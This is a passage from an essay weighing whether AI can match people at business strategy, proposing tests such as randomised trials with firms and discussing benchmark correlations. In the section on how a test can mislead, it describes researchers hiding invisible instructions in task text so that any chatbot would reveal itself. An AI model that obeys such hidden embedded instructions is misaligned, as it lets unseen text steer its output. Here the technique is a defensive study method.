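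Missing context affects both strategy and software engineering. The models in *EuroExec* couldn't ask the company for its accounts, and Ozturk Birim and colleagues got better-justified advice once experts had answered questions about the problem. METR's contractors also lacked context in their software work. Over-agreeableness affects both fields too. A coding agent that accepts a flawed instruction may build the wrong program, although a failed test can reveal that mistake sooner than a year of falling profits would reveal a bad strategy.

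Long execution is a problem for any agent. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps to run a shop, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake from which it never recovers. The chance that it gets through all the steps is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

or about 14%. If that risk fell to 1 in 10,000, the chance would rise to about 82%. A small improvement in everyday reliability can therefore look like a large improvement in business skill. Coding agents have made rapid progress on longer tasks, and the steadier results on *Vending-Bench* may have the same cause.

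The battery simulation is harder to explain in this way. It lasted only eight rounds, the program supplied the current figures each time, and no customer asked for a discount. GPT-5 and the other weaker models still put too little money into the new technology, even after the researchers removed the firing rule or told the models what to focus on. That looks like a poor strategic choice, at least by the simulation's standards.

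But o3-mini and other small models did well in the same simulation with the same information, which suggests that language models can, in principle, balance a profitable business against an uncertain future. The later models probably failed because of how developers trained them, perhaps by rewarding careful answers to well-defined problems.

The rejected research papers may be better evidence that strategic thinking is harder to automate, because the agents had shown they could do the engineering. But it isn't clear whether the agents chose the wrong experiments, misjudged the results or didn't know what specialists would find convincing. Only the first two would be failures of judgment, and researchers could reduce the third by giving the agents more context.

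## What evidence would separate the two views

Evidence can separate the two views only if they predict different results. A rejected research paper or a loss-making shop fits both, because supporters of either view can accept that AI is currently worse at strategy than at coding. The following five tests could separate the views.

| Test | Prediction on the difficulty view | Prediction on the parity view |
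|---|---|---|
| Match coding and strategy for feedback, context and task length | AI still does much worse at strategy, relative to skilled people | Most of the gap closes |
| Track strategy scores as models become more capable | They level off while coding scores keep rising | They rise at about the same rate as coding scores |
| Train a model on simulated strategy, then give it fresh real decisions | The gains stay inside the simulator | A good part of the gains carries over |
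| Give AI long, vaguely specified software projects | AI automates them well before strategy | They resist automation about as much as strategy does |
| Let AI choose the questions and options | It predicts better than people but chooses questions and options worse | It does both better, given the same context |

### Giving coding the feedback that strategy gets

Because nobody can give strategy the feedback that coding has, a researcher could instead reduce the feedback in coding. She would start with two copies of a model that has had no reinforcement learning on code. She would train one copy as usual, on many thousands of tasks with full test suites. She would train the other on only 500 tasks, scoring one attempt at each and reversing a random 30% of the scores.

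If the second copy ended up about as far behind skilled programmers as models are behind skilled strategists, poor feedback would be enough to explain the gap. If it still coded much better than it did strategy, something else would have to contribute. Pretraining complicates the comparison, because public text contains far more worked examples of code than of strategic decisions. A strict test would also reduce the amount of code in the pretraining data.

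The closest existing result is the Kickstarter tournament, which equalised context by giving people and models the same summaries. The best models won. But the tournament had no coding task for comparison, its outcomes were known within weeks, and it tested only forecasting.

The evidence on vague software projects is also incomplete. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. According to OpenAI's figures, its agents struggle with ordinary work inside the company. But METR used only tasks that could be scored automatically, and nobody has measured strategy on the same scale.

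A vague software project often includes strategic choices, such as what to build, so a failure could come from either the strategy or the engineering. A better test would use projects with a fixed goal but poor instructions, such as replacing a twenty-year-old payroll program whose rules nobody wrote down. If AI completed those projects but still failed at strategy when given similar records and time, that would strongly support the difficulty view.

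### Does foresight rise with general capability?

Csaszar and colleagues compared their 19 models' Kickstarter results with the models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, hard academic questions), LiveCodeBench (coding) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). They fitted a separate linear regression for each test, then one that included all three. The table gives the difference in rank correlation associated with a test score one standard deviation higher, with the standard error in brackets.

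| Test | On its own | With all three tests included | Share of variation explained on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 0.084 (0.029) | 0.154 (0.052) | 32% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.045 (0.034) | −0.051 (0.078) | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.029 (0.035) | −0.037 (0.062) | 4% |

Only the HLE results are statistically significant. A model that scored 8 percentage points higher on HLE (about one standard deviation among these models) tended to have a rank correlation about 0.08 higher. The models' average rank correlation was 0.51. Together, the three tests explained 44% of the variation.

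The paper's text gives the effect of HLE as roughly 0.15 with all three tests included. That figure depends on comparing models with similar coding and knowledge scores but different HLE scores, and few such models exist. HLE and coding scores correlated at about 0.84 across the 19 models. One useful pair is GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and GPT-5 Nano. Both scored 76.3% on coding, but GPT-5 scored 18.4% on HLE while Nano scored 7.6%, and Nano did substantially worse on Kickstarter.

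Csaszar and colleagues conclude that foresight depends on connecting ideas and reasoning across fields rather than on recalling facts or following procedures. They call the analysis exploratory, and there are good reasons for caution. Five of the 19 models are versions of GPT-5, and three of those are the same model at different settings, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The smallest Gemma model beat the largest. DeepSeek's reasoning model ranked the projects worse than its ordinary one, while Grok's reasoning version did far better than its non-reasoning version.

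The foresight scores were noisy too. The models' rankings on the first and second sets of projects correlated at only about 0.54. If that fairly measures how repeatable the scores are, even a perfect test of foresight would correlate at only about √0.54, or 0.73, with the results of one tournament, compared with 0.57 for HLE.

Supporters of the parity view can point out that models with higher scores on a test of general reasoning tended to show more foresight. Supporters of the difficulty view can reply that foresight had no clear link with coding, so progress in coding may not carry over to it. The analysis compares models at one date, so it can't show what happens as models improve, which is what the two sides dispute. Allen and McDonald compared generations of models, and several newer ones did worse in their battery simulation, but one deterministic game is weak evidence of a general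 limit.

A better test would repeat the tournament every few months with new projects and new models, and chart the results beside coding scores. Researchers would also have to estimate the highest achievable score. If luck matters so much that even a perfect forecaster would reach only 0.80, AI scores that level off at 0.78 are close to the maximum, and the plateau isn't evidence of a limit in AI.

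### Practice in simulators and unasked questions

Csaszar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from robotics, which trains robots in a simulator with accurate physics before they work in the real world. Strategy would need "market engines", simulations that preserve the causes and effects of competition. The nearest result comes from Turtel and colleagues, whose forecasting model also got better at answering questions from a different source. But they trained it on real events, not simulated ones, and tested only its forecasts.

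If practice in a market engine didn't help a model with real decisions, the reason might be that the engine simulates markets inaccurately. Researchers could check this by having managers practise in it too. If the managers' later decisions improved and the model's didn't, the problem would more likely be the model than the engine.

Testing how well AI chooses questions and options needs a different experiment. An AI system and a human strategist could each study a firm's raw records, write down the question its owners should be asking, and list the options. The system and a second strategist would then each choose one plan from each list. With enough firms, comparing the four sets of plans would show whether AI is weak at framing problems, at choosing plans, or at both.

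Existing evidence on framing is mixed. METR's staff found AI-designed tests useless, and the NeurIPS authors rejected the agents' papers. But Karim Lakhani writes in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that experts judged AI-generated business strategies more valuable than those from human crowds. All three results rest on judges' opinions, and the last compares AI with a crowd of volunteers rather than a company's board.

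### How a test can mislead

The answers may already be in a model's training data. A model asked whether Apple should design its own laptop chips can draw on accounts of what happened, and changing the names may not prevent this. The best protection is to test models on decisions whose outcomes are not yet known. Csaszar and colleagues also checked that Google searches using reasonable keywords from their anonymous summaries rarely found the projects.

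Judges may reward fluent prose. Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 got higher marks for their writing, even on the case where it made them more likely to be wrong. One editor could put every plan into the same plain format to reduce this effect. A weak idea can still sound reasonable in that format, so judges' scores also need checking against later results.

The human comparison group can be weak, and some of its members may be using AI, which would make the human baseline partly a measure of AI. Csaszar and colleagues added invisible instructions to the project descriptions for any chatbot to use particular words. They also logged copying and pasting, and treated anyone who typed faster than 100 words a minute as having used AI. These checks, together with attention tests, reduced the group from 368 managers to 346.

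Survivorship can distort a test even when researchers choose the cases in advance. Csaszar and colleagues left a few projects out of their second set because Kickstarter had removed them. The effect could be large in a study of firms. Suppose 10 of 100 firms close and the other 90 grow by 30%. The survivors' average growth is 30%, but the average for all 100 firms is 17% if each closure counts as −100%.

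When many systems are compared, luck tends to inflate the top score. If 19 systems ranked 30 projects independently and at random, the best ranking would have an average correlation of about 0.34 with the actual outcomes. A researcher should therefore name the system before the test or retest the winner on new cases. Luck is even harder to rule out for a single strategist, who might need to make 153 decisions to show modest skill.

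The hardest mistake to avoid in testing strategic thinking is using a problem that someone has already framed. The Kickstarter summaries set out the need, the product and the risks under separate headings, but a strategist normally has to do that work. A test of the whole job has to start from messy records and people who disagree.

### A trial with real firms

The most direct test would randomly give firms a strategy made by AI or by a person, then wait to see how the firms did. It could work like this:

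1. Researchers recruit small firms that face a choice like the bakery's. The owners agree in advance to follow the plan they receive unless it is illegal or they can't pay for it.
2. A computer assigns each firm at random to an AI system or to an experienced strategist who works without AI.
3. The system and the strategist get the same records, the same number of days and the same right to question staff. Nobody tells them what the problem is.
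4. An editor puts each plan into a standard format and doesn't tell the owners who made it.
5. Two years later, the researchers measure the growth in gross profit, which is sales minus the direct cost of what the firm sold. A firm that has closed counts as −100%.

Suppose growth has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across firms, and one kind of strategy is truly better by 10 points on average. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting this and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Because either kind of strategy might be better, the test has to be two-sided, and the multiplier for the false alarm rises from the 1.645 used in earlier calculations to 1.96. The number of firms in each group is

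n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × (40 / 10)² ≈ 251

or about 502 in total. The answer is very sensitive to the size of the difference. If the true difference were 5 points, each group would need about 1,005 firms, while 63 would be enough for a difference of 20. Allowing for each firm's earlier growth would help. If that had a correlation of 0.5 with later growth, the number would fall by a quarter, to about 188.

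#### What each result would mean

A clear win for the AI plans would be strong evidence against the difficulty view, at least for firms and decisions of this kind. A tie would be harder to interpret. With 251 firms in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the AI plans could still be somewhat worse. Both kinds of plan might also be worthless, which a third group of 251 firms that kept their own plans would help to check.

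A loss for AI would not refute the parity view, because the strategists might have had more relevant practice or been better at getting staff to talk. Researchers could test the second explanation by having the same system also write software for the same firms, using the same records and interviews, in competition with hired programmers. If it matched the programmers but lost to the strategists, missing context would be a weak explanation for the loss. Lack of practice could still explain it until researchers had trained the system on the results and run the trial again, perhaps several times.

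#### Cost, compliance and delay

If each human-made strategy cost €20,000, all 251 would cost about €5 million, excluding the cost of measuring results. The number of firms is realistic, since the Kenyan trial in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* was larger, but that trial had no human strategists to compare with the AI adviser.

Owners may also break their promise. If 60% of the firms follow their plans and the rest do what they would have done anyway, the average difference falls from 10 points to 6, and each group then needs almost 700 firms. The researchers should compare the groups as the computer assigned them, including the owners who ignored their plans, because those owners may have been the most cautious or the best informed.

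Delay is the most awkward problem. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered a trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, that encourages some new ventures to use AI and runs for almost 16 months, to the end of December 2026. Publication can take even longer. The experiment with the consultants appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). By then the model it tested, GPT-4, was several generations old.

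If the model wins, it matters less that it is outdated, since its successors will probably do at least as well, although the battery simulation is a reminder that they might not. If it loses, people can always say that a newer model would have won. To test that claim, researchers could keep each firm's original records and ask newer models to make plans from them. But they would know how a new plan turned out only if it was close to the one the firm carried out.

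### Cheaper tests

In the talk *AI Needs Clinical Trials*, Lakhani (2025) described experiments at the Boston Consulting Group and the household goods maker Procter & Gamble. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as two-person human teams. The introduction to *Can AI Do Strategy?* presents such clinical trials as Lakhani's agenda for research on strategy. For instance, a large company could randomly choose which product teams get AI help with their next market plan.

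These trials use real staff and can finish in months. But they mostly test people who work with AI, so they can show that AI is useful without showing that it could do the job alone. Companies are also unlikely to randomise their largest decisions, which matter most to the dispute.

Sealed predictions are a much cheaper test. When companies announce new markets, products or acquisitions, AI systems and human strategists could each predict the results and archive their answers. Nobody would have to follow a plan, and a study could cover hundreds of companies. However, the test would measure only forecasting, and it would not show how the rejected options would have turned out.

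Early outcome measures are the quickest substitutes. The introduction to *Can AI Do Strategy?* suggests measuring the breadth and novelty of the options, whether the analogies are valid, whether the causal model is coherent, and whether the strategist's confidence is justified. Researchers could score most of these within days, even for plans that nobody carries out, but the scores would not be linked to results. In the experiment by Kanis and colleagues, for example, breadth rose but foresight didn't.

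Benchmark scores are even easier to get, because they already exist. Csaszar and colleagues suggest looking for benchmarks that reliably track foresight, so that developers don't have to wait for real outcomes. HLE is the best candidate so far, but it explained only about a third of the variation between models, and training a model to do well on it might raise the score without improving the model's foresight.

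### Csaszar's five propositions

In his essay in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Felipe Csaszar offers five propositions for researchers to test. Most are compatible with both views.

| Proposition | Could both sides accept it? |
|---|---|
| People working with AI will beat people alone on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes | Yes, because AI might still do badly alone |
| Firms that build their decision processes around AI will gain lasting advantages, even though everyone has AI tools | Yes, because it is about which firms profit |
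| Organisations that develop and use AI foresight tools will move resources more effectively under uncertainty and outperform competitors | Yes, because people could still make every choice |
| Several AI agents that debate and filter options will do better than a single prompt on novelty, quality, feasibility and foresight | Yes, because it compares AI only with other AI |
| AI systems that combine generation, evaluation and large-scale search will find options that human teams systematically overlook | Yes as worded, but not if AI must also recognise which options are good |

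Testing the proposition about debating agents could still provide some evidence. If debate greatly improved foresight in unfamiliar situations, earlier failures would look more like the result of too little work on the systems than a permanent limit.

The proposition about search bears most directly on the dispute, but it is too easy to satisfy. A system that lists a million options will include some that any team overlooked. Teppo Felin objects that a model can't identify which options deserve attention, so a fair test would let the system choose only one.

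The bakery chain could run a small version of this test in its sixty shops. The managers and an AI system would each submit one new idea without seeing the other's, and the chain would try each idea in 20 randomly chosen shops and leave the other 20 unchanged. One chain's result would prove little, but a few hundred such contests would show whose ideas earn more. If the system's ideas usually won, Felin's objection would be hard to maintain. If they kept losing even after the system had trained on the results of hundreds of earlier contests, scarce feedback would no longer be a good explanation for the losses.
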